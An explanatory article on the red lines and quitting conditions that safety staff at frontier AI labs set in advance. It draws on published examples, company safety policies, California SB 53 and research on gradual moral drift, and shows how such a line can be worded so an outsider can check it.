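# Red lines and quitting conditions set in advance by safety staff at frontier AI labs

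## What is a precommitted quitting condition?

A researcher joins an advanced AI company because it has promised to stop training its models if its safeguards fall behind. Before her first day, she writes down that she will resign if the company breaks that promise, and she shows the note to a friend. Two years later, the company follows its own procedure for amending its safety policy and removes the promise.

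Her note is a precommitted quitting condition, an advance statement of what would make an employee of an AI company resign or speak out. The idea has supporters among safety staff at frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models) and among some critics of those labs. It is a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly or under pressure. It is a weak form, since no court will enforce the note and she can tear it up. Any force it has comes from her own sense of having promised and from the people who know about it. The note also has a gap, because it covers a broken promise and the company has amended one instead.

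### The four parts

A complete quitting condition has a trigger, a promised action, a witness and a review date. Many real ones lack one or two of these.

The trigger is the event or state of affairs that brings the condition into force. A hard line has a trigger that anyone with access to the facts could observe, such as the company releasing a model without the tests it promised. A soft line depends on the person's own judgement that something has gone wrong, for instance that she no longer trusts the leadership. Hard lines are easier for a friend to check, but also easier for a company to evade. Soft lines can cover events that nobody foresaw, but they rely on the person's judgement, which the job may be changing.

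The promised action is to resign, speak out, or both. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggested that lab employees publicly adopt two levels of commitment. At a yellow line, an employee seriously considers reversing course, and at a red line, she has already committed to doing so. An employee who reaches a yellow line, thinks hard and stays has therefore kept her word.

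A witness is anyone who knows the condition and could notice a breach, such as a friend, a manager, a group of colleagues or the public. In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, Lovkush recounts, from admittedly shaky memory, a conversation with a researcher who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable. Lovkush proposed that such researchers publish their red lines. The researcher objected that this would become a checkbox exercise, with people pasting in a standard statement that had no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that researchers post a plainer statement every six months, saying that they had reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. Lovkush expected fewer people to post that without having reflected. By the end of the conversation, the proposal had shrunk to a private talk every six months with one other person, on the employee's terms.

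That proposal also sets the review date. A condition written in 2023 may refer to a policy, committee or kind of model that no longer exists in 2026, and someone has to update it. But the review is also the easiest time to relax a line that has become inconvenient, so it helps if the witness sees the old and new wording side by side and hears the reason for the change.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models, published something close to a quitting condition when he announced the move. The company had agreed that he could write freely on most subjects without its approval. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that if he found he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted to do, he would view this as "a strong reason to leave". The trigger is soft, the action is that of a yellow line, anyone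 who reads his website is a witness, and there is no review date.

### Neighbouring ideas

Someone who sets a quitting condition thinks the work is acceptable today but might stop being so. *Do you work at an AI lab?* instead urges staff to resign now, on the view that the case against the work is already complete. The two camps can agree about which events would be terrible and disagree only about whether enough of them have happened. Critics may suspect that a condition is a comfortable way to put off the question, and it could easily be that if the trigger is vague and never reviewed.

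A precommitted quitting condition differs from a company's own red lines, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company has promised to add safeguards or stop. Managers apply those red lines, whereas a quitting condition binds only the employee who sets it, though employees often use a company red line as the trigger.

Campaigners have also asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI, such as a ban on systems over which people would lose meaningful control. A government that adopted one could enforce it with inspections and penalties, but an employee can enforce her own quitting condition only by quitting.

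### What the companies have promised

Many triggers refer to a company's safety policy. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, describes the common form of these policies as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not ready.

The primer's worked example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer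 that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

Deciding whether a model has reached such a threshold takes judgement. Companies can't test this directly, because that would involve amateurs building weapons, so they rely mostly on easier substitutes such as exam-style biology questions. A poor score suggests that the danger is some way off, but a good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions and because passing the test is easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. Companies can allow for this by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. An employee whose red line is "the company releases a model past its threshold without the safeguards" therefore depends on measurements that a few colleagues make and interpret.

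Some of the companies' promises were also firmer than others. In the versions the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024, OpenAI promised to release only models it rated "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and to continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", and that it would choose the safeguards for each threshold case by case.

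Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included both. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

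That last figure matters most for anyone who ties a quitting condition to a policy. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and a company can rewrite its own policy. California has since added some legal constraints through Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 (text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that trains the largest models and has revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These companies therefore break California law if they violate their frameworks, but not, at least under this provision, if they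 weaken them and publish an explanation.

For this reason, people inside and outside the companies read the promises differently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy describes the original as a "v1" that was always going to change, and reports frustration that others had read it as something more. The critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the same rewrite as the company "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits Anthropic with more integrity for dropping them openly than it would have shown by breaking them quietly. An employee whose quitting condition mentions only "violation" has, perhaps without noticing, accepted that the company may rewrite its policy.

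### Shares, exit and voice

Staff at these companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, or rights to shares, that vest (become theirs) on a schedule. People who leave normally lose whatever has not yet vested. A common schedule at American technology companies lasts four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting after the first year and the rest in equal monthly portions. On those terms, someone with a grant of 4,000 shares who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,500 and gives up 2,500. If the share price has tripled since the grant, the shares given up are worth three times as much as when they were granted.

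The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024), notes that some people find "golden handcuffs" keep them from leaving as soon as they think they should. It advises people to be ready to quit by avoiding any financial or psychological position that would make leaving very hard, and by keeping savings and friends outside the company. Vesting also gives people a reason to keep waiting, since another portion is always coming. A quitting condition that sets a deadline for acting is harder to postpone than one that only promises to leave.

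The usual terms for an employee's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. In a later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), he defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and he added that a person may use both. For an employee, exit is resignation, and voice ranges from asking a question in a meeting to sending a memo to the board.

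Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to a complaint when they know the person complaining could leave, whether or not she threatens to. He also warned that where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the members who would have objected loudest. A quitting condition is an attempt to keep the benefit while avoiding this loss. The employee stays, argues from inside, and lets it be known at what point she would leave. The influence she gains this way is greatest before she resigns. Afterwards she may still be heard as an outsider, but she can no longer threaten to leave.

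### Three claims for the device

Supporters claim that a condition written early guards against drift, the gradual change in a company's conduct or an employee's standards through steps that each look small. The forum commenter who proposed yellow and red lines had in mind people being "frogboiled", and hypothesized that this happens because people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and because they overestimate their influence on others relative to others' influence on them. In support of the second hypothesis, the commenter argued that nearly everyone thinks of themselves as a net influencer, though net influence must sum to zero across a group. This doesn't show whether a particular safety researcher influences others more than they are influenced. The commenter was also open to the reply that no safeguard of this kind works.

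Carlsmith expects people to absorb a good deal of their beliefs from those around them, and he plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views. But he won't promise that his views will never move closer to his new colleagues', since he might learn something true. A quitting condition that guarded against every change of mind would also guard against learning, so a good one has to distinguish learning from drift. This is easier when the condition depends on what the company does rather than on what the employee believes.

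The claim that quitting conditions give staff leverage applies Hirschman's point to one workplace. It holds that a company that knows what would make its staff resign will weigh the loss of those staff before it acts. This requires the company to know the condition, believe it and mind losing the person, so a condition kept private gives no leverage. 80,000 Hours mentions internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation as options for an employee who sees serious harm, but adds that in many cases they probably won't make a difference and could backfire. It advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's decisions.

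The remaining claim is about outsiders, who may infer that a lab is safe because respected safety researchers work there. Carlsmith says he wrote publicly about his move partly because it risked signalling more endorsement than he meant. Published quitting conditions could make the inference more precise. If people know what would make a researcher leave, and she is still there, they have some evidence that it has not happened.

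How much evidence depends on how likely she is to act. Let $p$ be an outsider's estimate, before looking, that the company has crossed her line, and $q$ the chance that she would notice and leave if it had. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she would not leave for any other reason. Then, on finding her still employed, the outsider should put the probability of a crossing at

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

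If $p$ is one half, the estimate falls to one in six when $q$ is 80 per cent, but only to about 47 per cent when $q$ is 10 per cent. In the second case, the outsider learns almost nothing from her presence. The researcher at the party, who feared that people would paste in a standard statement with no consequences, was in effect predicting that $q$ would be close to zero for most of those who signed.

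## What do the proposed conditions say?

The most detailed list in public is that of Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021. During a forum argument about whether the company had really put safety first, he wrote that he had drawn up lines for himself and would quit if Anthropic crossed one. A reader asked what they were. Hatfield-Dodds wasn't comfortable giving a full or exact list, but he offered a sample of what would lead him to quit:

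- coming to think that Anthropic was on net bad for the world;
- the abolition, without a good replacement, of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board;
- "severe or willful violation" of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published policy on the safeguards that more capable models need, "or misleading the public about it";
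- losing trust in the integrity of the leadership.

He described some of his lines as hard ("if $event happens") and others as soft ("if in my best judgement"). He wrote some before he joined and others when a topic came up later. Anthropic had no RSP until September 2023, so he must have added the line about it as an employee, when the job could already have been shaping his standards.

Alongside his soft lines, Hatfield-Dodds also recorded how he would judge whether to leave. His clearest rule is that he "won't count my pay or pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving". Many people who join a lab out of concern about AI have promised to give away much of their money, and they can justify staying another year for the charities' sake. His rule excludes that reason as well as the plainly selfish one, but it doesn't say when he should leave.

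### What the wording leaves open

Other forum users tested the sample almost at once. One asked whether "severe" and "willful" in the RSP line apply only to violating the policy or also to misleading the public about it. The answer mattered because the same person thought Anthropic's leaders had somewhat willfully let the public and their own staff keep a convenient misconception about the RSP, though not in a way that amounted to a severe violation. If any misleading counts, then on that account the line had already been crossed and Hatfield-Dodds should have quit. If only severe misleading counts, it probably hadn't been crossed.

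The LTBT line refers to abolition, so it protects the trust's formal powers but not its influence. If the trustees began approving whatever the company proposed, the line would not be crossed. The critic believed that the trust had the legal power to control the board but used little of it. Hatfield-Dodds disagreed, pointing out that nobody can change the trust's right to appoint a majority without the trust's own approval, that the company consults it on changes to the RSP, and that it receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company moves ahead with a release. Both could be right, since Hatfield-Dodds was describing formal powers and the critic was describing influence.

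The critic's suggestions for strengthening the trust could have filled that gap. They included a full-time trustee and a safety researcher who reports to the trustees and whom Anthropic cannot fire. An employee who wanted a red line about real oversight could use either as a test, because an outsider can check whether a trustee works full time far more easily than whether the trustees have influence.

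"Without a good replacement" is also soft, so the condition has a hard trigger and a soft exception. Many proposed red lines have this form, and people will argue about the exception.

### Reasons to leave, and evidence for leaving

Carlsmith's condition about public writing, which he published in November 2025, is less precise than it looks. He listed several things that might keep him from writing as much as he wants: Anthropic's sign-off on anything about his work there, informal social pressure, confidential information, the scrutiny of a lab employee's words, and being busy. Only some of these are Anthropic's doing. If he published little in 2027, his readers couldn't tell which of them were responsible, and he might find it hard to tell himself.

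He also wrote that if he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, he hopes he will simply admit that he messed up and leave. In a footnote, he added that he would most likely leave because he could do better work elsewhere, rather than because of the ethics of working for such a company. His departure would therefore be weak evidence about Anthropic unless he said which reason applied. People who set a quitting condition would do well to also promise to explain why they leave, even if the reason is mundane.

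In a list of questions for Anthropic's staff, Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, asked whether they could "pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave". In science, researchers pre-register a study by publishing what they will measure before they see the results, so that they can't later pick the measure that best supports their theory. Samin also asked staff to compare how likely the company's conduct would be if its leaders were honest with how likely it would be if they cared mainly about winning the race and had to hide this from employees who cared about safety.

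That comparison can catch a gradual build-up of evidence that event-based lines miss. Suppose an employee thinks there is a one in five chance that her leaders are misleading her. Three awkward things then happen, each twice as likely if they are misleading her as if they are not, and each too small to cross any line. Her odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, then to 1:1, then to 2:1. She should now think it more likely than not that she is being misled, even though nothing dramatic happened. The arithmetic assumes that the three events are independent of one another, both if her leaders are misleading her and if they are not. If all three result from one decision, she should count them as something closer to one event. Still, an employee can write down in advance that she will keep such a tally and the odds at which she will act.

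One participant in the discussion of Samin's post thought coordinated deception was extremely implausible, partly because so many people at Anthropic had already quit OpenAI in protest at that kind of behaviour. This person thought ordinary failures were likelier: biased beliefs about what serves the mission, self-serving choices about what to report, and important tasks that nobody in a growing company gets round to. Samin said this was closer to his own model than the picture of two neat worlds. If so, Hatfield-Dodds's red line about integrity covers the rarer problem. Only his broadest line, about Anthropic being net bad for the world, would cover a company that does harm under sincere leaders.

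### Proposals without a list

On 9 April 2025, a forum user named Jason suggested public yellow and red lines in a reply to Elmore (2025), *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. Elmore wanted lab staff to quit at once. Jason took no position on that and asked how people who stayed could limit the risk, with ideas that included public lines and a plan for evaluating, as objectively as possible, whether the job was influencing them. Jason did not propose any particular lines, and choosing them is the hard part.

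Lovkush's August 2026 proposal, the statement or conversation every six months, doesn't require red lines. Lovkush thought that somebody might sincerely post a generic list of them and then change their mind. The Anthropic researcher at the party, who had dismissed written lines, also disliked the first version of the conversation, expecting to be interrogated by a roomful of safety people. Lovkush still concluded that lab employees who worry about catastrophic risk should publish their lines regularly and say whether they would leave.

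A regular review addresses the slow accumulation that Samin worried about, because it takes place on schedule whether or not anything has happened. But like a yellow line, it commits the employee only to thinking, so she could reflect honestly every six months for ten years and stay throughout.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Comparable lists from staff at the other two companies are hard to find. The available material is mostly reasons people gave as they left. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on the departures of 2024, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI after "losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Stated in advance, this would be a soft line like Hatfield-Dodds's line about trust, because it names no event and a colleague with the same information might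 have remained confident.

William Saunders, who spent three years on alignment work at OpenAI, resigned that February. He later published principles for people who work on AGI, one of which is to avoid imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He first suggested that the benefits might have to be about ten times the harms. A reader objected that almost no responsible developer could ever act under that rule, and Saunders replaced the figure with something like a 95 per cent chance of doing net good, after allowing for one's own bias. The judgement is still subjective, but the number makes it harder to fudge, since an employee who privately puts the chance at 60 per cent can't settle the question by telling herself that the benefits probably outweigh the risks.

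Saunders also mentioned that someone working at a lab could keep in mind how good the prospects of a campaign to pause AI would have to look before they would quit and endorse it. Unlike most red lines, this one depends on the alternatives getting better rather than the company getting worse. Better alternatives are just as good a reason to leave, but they are much easier to overlook while working at a lab.

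The nearest thing at Google DeepMind to red lines set in advance is a public pledge from 2018, which many people outside the company also signed. DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, promised not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. The pledge's subject is far more concrete than "net bad for the world", but it does not specify what signatories will do if their employer starts supporting such weapons.

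In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a safety researcher there, filled in the missing action by reasoning that Dean had in effect already agreed to quit if Google sold its AI to the Pentagon for all lawful uses. Someone who signed could reply that selling AI without a ban on autonomous weapons differs from supporting them. Turner considered this defence but rejected it, arguing that a company that gives up its ability to restrict uses has chosen not to know, and that this doesn't excuse it.

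His argument moves the trigger from the use of a model in a weapon to the signing of a contract. Journalists report contracts, whereas Google's staff would almost certainly never hear about the use of a model in a weapon, as Turner pointed out. The same approach is useful to an employee drafting a line. If the event she fears would be invisible, she can look for an earlier, more visible one that makes it possible. The drawback is that she may resign over a contract that never leads to the harm.

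Turner thought that a pledge-signer in this position had three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or quit. These would serve as the default for any public promise that doesn't specify an action. His own reasons became fully public only when he left. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents dated 15 July, lists them as ethical concerns and the failure of his internal efforts to secure safeguards. Turner recalled that on 1 January he had recorded a prediction about whether he would leave during the year. Such a forecast takes little effort to add to a red line. If an employee thinks her company has a 40 per cent chance of crossing her line this year but gives herself only a 5 per cent chance of leaving, she doesn't expect to quit if the line is crossed, and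 she can reconsider either the line or her commitment to it.

### Comparing the triggers

The table sets out the triggers from these lists and pledges, with who could tell that each had occurred.

| Trigger | Who could tell | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The company is net bad for the world | Only the person who set the line | Compared with what, and over what period |
| The LTBT is abolished without a good replacement | Anyone, for the abolition | What "good" means; a trust that exists but does little |
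| Severe or willful violation of the RSP | Staff with access, sometimes outsiders | Severity, intent, and whether amendment counts |
| Leadership loses the person's trust | Only the person who set the line | How many lapses, and by whom |
| Too little room for public writing | Readers see the output, not the cause | Company pressure or a full diary |
| Support for lethal autonomous weapons | Anyone, for a reported contract; almost nobody, for use | Whether an unrestricted sale is support |

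The triggers also differ in timing. "I no longer trust the leadership" always comes late, because it applies only after the person has changed her mind, and the line is supposed to help her before then. The abolition of a trust could also come late, because a company that wanted to be rid of its trustees could ignore them for years first. A signed contract or a newly published policy comes earlier, when there may still be time to object but the damage is only a possibility.

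Soft lines are still useful, since probably nobody who joined a lab in 2021 had a hard line about what the Pentagon might demand in 2026. So it is sensible that Hatfield-Dodds combines specific events with two very broad judgements. But the broad judgements can make the specific ones redundant. If every doubtful case under the RSP line depends on whether the leadership is trustworthy, the RSP line adds nothing. When a critic raised this objection in 2026, he named particular acts that would count, such as knowingly misleading content in a risk report or retaliation against someone who reports a breach of the policy. Those examples are much better lines than the original, and he could have listed them from the start.

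### Public and private lines

Jason and, eventually, Lovkush wanted staff to publish their red lines. Hatfield-Dodds published some of his. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so the company knew about his condition from the first day.

When an employee publishes a red line, many people know about it, and the company can take it into account. But the company also learns exactly how far it can go. If she announces that she will leave when a model goes out without a risk report, her managers can meet her condition with a thin report. She can't publish some conditions at all, because stating them would reveal confidential plans. Strangers may also argue about whether the company has crossed a public line, as they did with Hatfield-Dodds. He found some of this wearying, and colleagues who saw the exchange may have decided to keep their own lists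 private.

In a more general argument about accountability, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says that the larger the audience a person answers to, the simpler the principles she can act on, because a crowd will judge her by whatever most of its members understand. If the audience is very small or thinks just as she does, nobody may notice when her conduct stops matching her words. He favours close scrutiny by a small group, done in a way that the wider public can see. For a quitting condition, that might mean giving the full text to two or three named people, at least one of them outside the company, and stating publicly that the text exists and who holds it.

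An employee who wants to prove when she wrote her red lines without revealing them can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but if she later reveals the text, anyone can run the program again and check that the strings match. Adding random characters to the document before computing the hash prevents others from testing guesses at a short list until one matches. The method shows that she didn't rewrite the list afterwards, but not that she wrote only one list.

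### Redrafting one line

Most people who set out to write a condition would probably begin with something like this:

*I will leave if the company breaks its safety policy.*

Two friends who both had all the facts could disagree about whether this had happened. They might differ over a report that came out a week late, or over a promise that the company deleted on Monday and acted against on Tuesday. The obvious repair is to fix the version:

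*I will leave if the company does anything that its safety policy of 1 March 2025 forbids.*

The company can no longer escape the line by editing the document. But the new wording also holds the company to the old policy, including its mistakes. Hatfield-Dodds thought the 2026 RSP was better than earlier versions, and under this draft he might have had to resign over a change he supported. Small revisions would also become grounds for resigning, even if they were reasonable. Carlsmith mentions a criticism that Anthropic had narrowed one of its security requirements so that it no longer covered employees who already had access to a model's weights. He thought the change might well have been reasonable.

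So the employee has to choose the promises that matter to her, and leave the others out:

*I will leave if the company trains a model past a danger threshold without the promised safeguards, or releases a model without first publishing a risk report.*

This draft doesn't cover housekeeping or any promise she didn't pick, and the second omission is a real loss if she picked badly. Its second half is also better than its first, because an outsider could check whether a report came out before a release by comparing two dates, but couldn't settle whether a model has passed a danger threshold.

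The stranger's test is therefore a reason for her to choose the report, including where a policy has become softer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* interprets the policy as now relying on arguments that seem reasonable to the company. Anyone can see whether the company has published an argument, but people will disagree about whether the argument is reasonable.

"Release" needs a definition too, or the company could call the launch a preview. She can say that a model is released once anyone other than employees and paid testers can use it. Then there is the possibility that the company removes the promise altogether, perhaps without saying so. The same commentary regards a silent change right before a release as especially bad, and a line that speaks only of an announcement would miss it. Finally, she needs an action, a deadline and a witness. With those added, the draft becomes:

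*I will resign if the company (a) lets anyone other than its employees and paid testers use a new model before it has published a risk report on that model, or (b) removes the promise to publish such reports from its policy, announced or not. If it puts this right within 30 days, I may stay. Otherwise I will give notice within 30 more days, whatever shares are about to vest, and tell my team that this is the reason. Priya has a copy, and I will send her any change to it with my reasons.*

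Suppose the company releases a model to customers on 3 June without a report. It has until 3 July to publish one, and if it doesn't, the employee must give notice by 2 August. Priya needs no technical knowledge to follow this, only the launch date, the company's website and a phone call to find out whether her friend still works there. Besides being lenient, the 30 days for repair give the employee a fixed period in which to argue her case.

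She made her condition about paperwork rather than safety so that an outsider could check it. It leaves out a lot, as conditions that outsiders can check usually do. The company could meet it by publishing a misleading report on time. It could also use a dangerous model internally, because the condition covers only customers. She would have stayed through the Pentagon contract, which no risk report would have prevented.

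She can recover some of this with a yellow line that relies on other people's judgement. She could, for instance, name three people who understand risk reports and don't work for the company, and promise that if two of them call a report misleading, she will reconsider her job within a month and send Priya her conclusion in writing. This condition is still soft, but it stops a biased employee from deciding alone that everything is fine. Outsiders have no information about the internal model, so for that line she would need a witness inside the company, and the line would have to stay private.

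Before signing her conditions, a staff member could show the draft to someone outside the field, with a few invented cases such as a late report, a quiet deletion or a launch to a single large customer, and ask which ones cross a line. If the reader's answers differ from hers, the wording needs more work. If the reader applies the wording correctly and she still wants to dispute an answer, she has found a line she doesn't intend to keep while it is still easy to change.

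## Does a line written in advance resist drift?

Drift can happen in the company or in the employee. If the company changes in small steps while her standards stay the same, a written line helps by reminding her where things began, because she would object if she saw the whole change at once. If her own standards change, she may remember where things began and no longer mind. A reminder won't help her then, and she needs some reason to defer to her earlier judgment even though she now disagrees with it.

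She may not be able to tell which has happened, because she would say "Testing works differently now, but it's fine" in either case, and also if it really were fine.

### Twenty steps of 5 per cent

Suppose a company has been spending 1,000 hours testing each new model for dangerous abilities, and starts cutting that time by 5 per cent at every release. One employee has decided to object to any cut of more than 10 per cent. After $n$ cuts, the testing time is $1000 \times 0.95^n$ hours.

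| Release | Hours of testing | Cut since the previous release | Cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 857 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 774 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 599 | 5% | 40% |
| 14 | 488 | 5% | 51% |
| 20 | 358 | 5% | 64% |

If she compares each release only with the one before, she never objects, and the company ends up doing about a third of the testing it began with. If she writes down the starting figure of 1,000 and compares each release with that, she objects at the third release.

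An annual review doesn't help much if it uses last year as its baseline. With five releases a year, the cut at each review is 23 per cent. Someone who tolerates cuts of up to a quarter will accept four in a row and end up at the same 358 hours.

A fall in testing hours doesn't by itself show that testing has got worse, because testing may have become more efficient, and 600 good hours are worth more than 1,000 bad ones. Hardly anything an employee cares about can be measured in hours anyway. For things that have no number, such as how much say the safety team has, she can write a dated description that she can check later: who was able to delay a launch in March 2024, when they last did it, and who, if anyone, overruled them. A specific record such as "Anna delayed the spring launch by two weeks" is much harder to misremember than "the safety team had real influence".

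### Do people judge by the last step?

Small steps that add up are a danger only to someone who judges each step by the one before it. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people do this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* and reported that they do. Their result has not held up, but the study's design illustrates the problem clearly.

In their first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money inside. To approve, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw identical estimates from the eleventh round to the sixteenth.

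Participants earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved, but the computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was bad. Approving a bad $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, a net gain of only 6 cents. Even so, over the last six rounds the gradual group approved 52 per cent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24 per cent. The abrupt group's approvals rose from 3 per cent in the round of the jump to 37 per cent five rounds later.

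A second study asked 74 participants to stop approving estimates after twelve rounds and estimate the money themselves. Their estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The gradual increase seemed to have changed what people saw as well as what they were willing to approve. But Gino and Bazerman acknowledged that participants might instead have thought they could get away with a slightly high figure, since a higher estimate paid more if it was within 10 per cent of the truth.

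If results of this kind were sound, they would suggest that an employee should write down the baseline and act soon after a line is crossed, because even an obvious jump starts to look normal within a few rounds. But Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and it had not confirmed the original results. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had the raw data, and that he lacked the data needed to reproduce the results. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* lists one failed replication of the paper, which may well be the same one. Gino lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after accusations of unethical behaviour that began in 2021,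 according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). None of this proves that the 2009 figures were false, and a failed replication doesn't prove that people notice gradual change, so the question remains as open as it was before 2009.

Other researchers have studied gradual change in people's own conduct, which is closer to the second kind of drift. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarizes experiments in which some participants had chances to cheat that started small and grew. They cheated at double the rate of people in the other conditions. The paper behind it, *The Slippery Slope* (2015), explains this by moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid disapproving of their own conduct, for instance by telling themselves that an act is harmless or somebody else's responsibility.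 An employee who signs off one slightly thin evaluation, and then a thinner one, is in roughly that position. The researchers advised managers to deal with minor lapses before they grow. For someone writing a quitting condition, this is an argument for including some small things she does herself as well as large things the company does.

Some people resist gradual pressure, however. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to a man secretly working with the researchers, one each time he failed at a task. Thirty per cent followed the commands to insult him, and most of the others stopped partway through. So people can notice an escalation while they are part of it. But the participants had the victim in front of them, unlike someone who works on a model's training.

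### What people expect of themselves

A quitting condition is partly a prediction of one's own courage, and people predict that badly. The same two psychologists and Paul van Lange later ran an experiment in which the experimenter asked 149 participants to write to fellow students, recommending a study of sensory deprivation that he had already described as harmful. They could comply, refuse, or report him to a research committee using forms in the room. Seventy-seven per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him.

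The researchers also described the situation to a separate group of 138 people and asked what they would do. Of these, 96 per cent said they would resist, but only 23 per cent of those who actually faced the situation did. The researchers found no significant differences in personality among those who obeyed, refused and reported, so being conscientious, or believing oneself to be, didn't predict much.

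This is a reason for readers to discount a published red line. Section one's formula for what an outsider can infer from a researcher staying at the company depends on $q$, the chance that she would notice a crossing and leave. If $q$ is 23 per cent, an outsider who gave even odds that the company had crossed her line should lower that probability only to about 44 per cent on learning that she is still there.

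It is unclear how much of the gap would carry over to a career. The participants had only minutes to decide and no warning, while an employee has weeks and friends to consult, which could narrow the gap. But she could also lose her income, her colleagues and a large number of shares, whereas the participants could lose only a stranger's approval. The experiment also doesn't test the main question, because nobody in it had written down an intention beforehand. It measures how far people fall short of their intentions without that help, which is the problem a written condition is meant to fix.

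### Ulysses had a crew

The usual picture of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast, told them to ignore him if he begged for release, and stopped their ears with wax so that they would not be tempted. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took this as his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). By his definition, a person binds herself when she carries out one decision now to make it more likely that she will carry out another later. She must do this by setting up some causal process in the outside world, so a firm resolution alone doesn't count.

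By that standard, a private list of red lines isn't self-binding. Ulysses stayed tied to the mast because his crew had bound him and had orders not to listen to him, but the person who writes a private list is also its judge and can amend it. When a line seems to have been crossed, she can decide that this wasn't quite what she meant by "severe", or that she understood less when she wrote the list. If nobody else has read it, she can also choose not to open the file.

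Even a weak commitment device can have some effect. Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer pooled 642 tests of if-then plans, in which a person decides "if situation X arises, then I will do Y" instead of only setting a goal. They found small to medium benefits. The plans helped more when people were strongly motivated and had rehearsed them.

This supports writing quitting conditions that pair a specific event with a specific act. It also suggests that the act should be small enough to do at once. "If a model goes out without a risk report, I will phone Priya that evening" resembles the plans in those experiments far more than "if a model goes out without a risk report, I will resign" does, and once an employee has made the call, it is harder to avoid following through. However, most of the research concerns things that people already want to do but tend to forget or put off,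 in situations where they can tell that the moment has arrived. An employee facing a red line may no longer want to leave, and she may sincerely doubt that the moment has come.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied something closer to self-binding in 2002. In a course for executives that required three papers, one class had evenly spaced deadlines and students in the other set their own, with a grade penalty for each day late. Students who set their own deadlines could have put all three at the end of the course without penalty, but most chose earlier dates, evidently to bind themselves. Their grades were still lower on average than those of the class with evenly spaced deadlines. In a proofreading task, people who set their own deadlines did better than people with a single final deadline but worse than people given evenly spaced ones.

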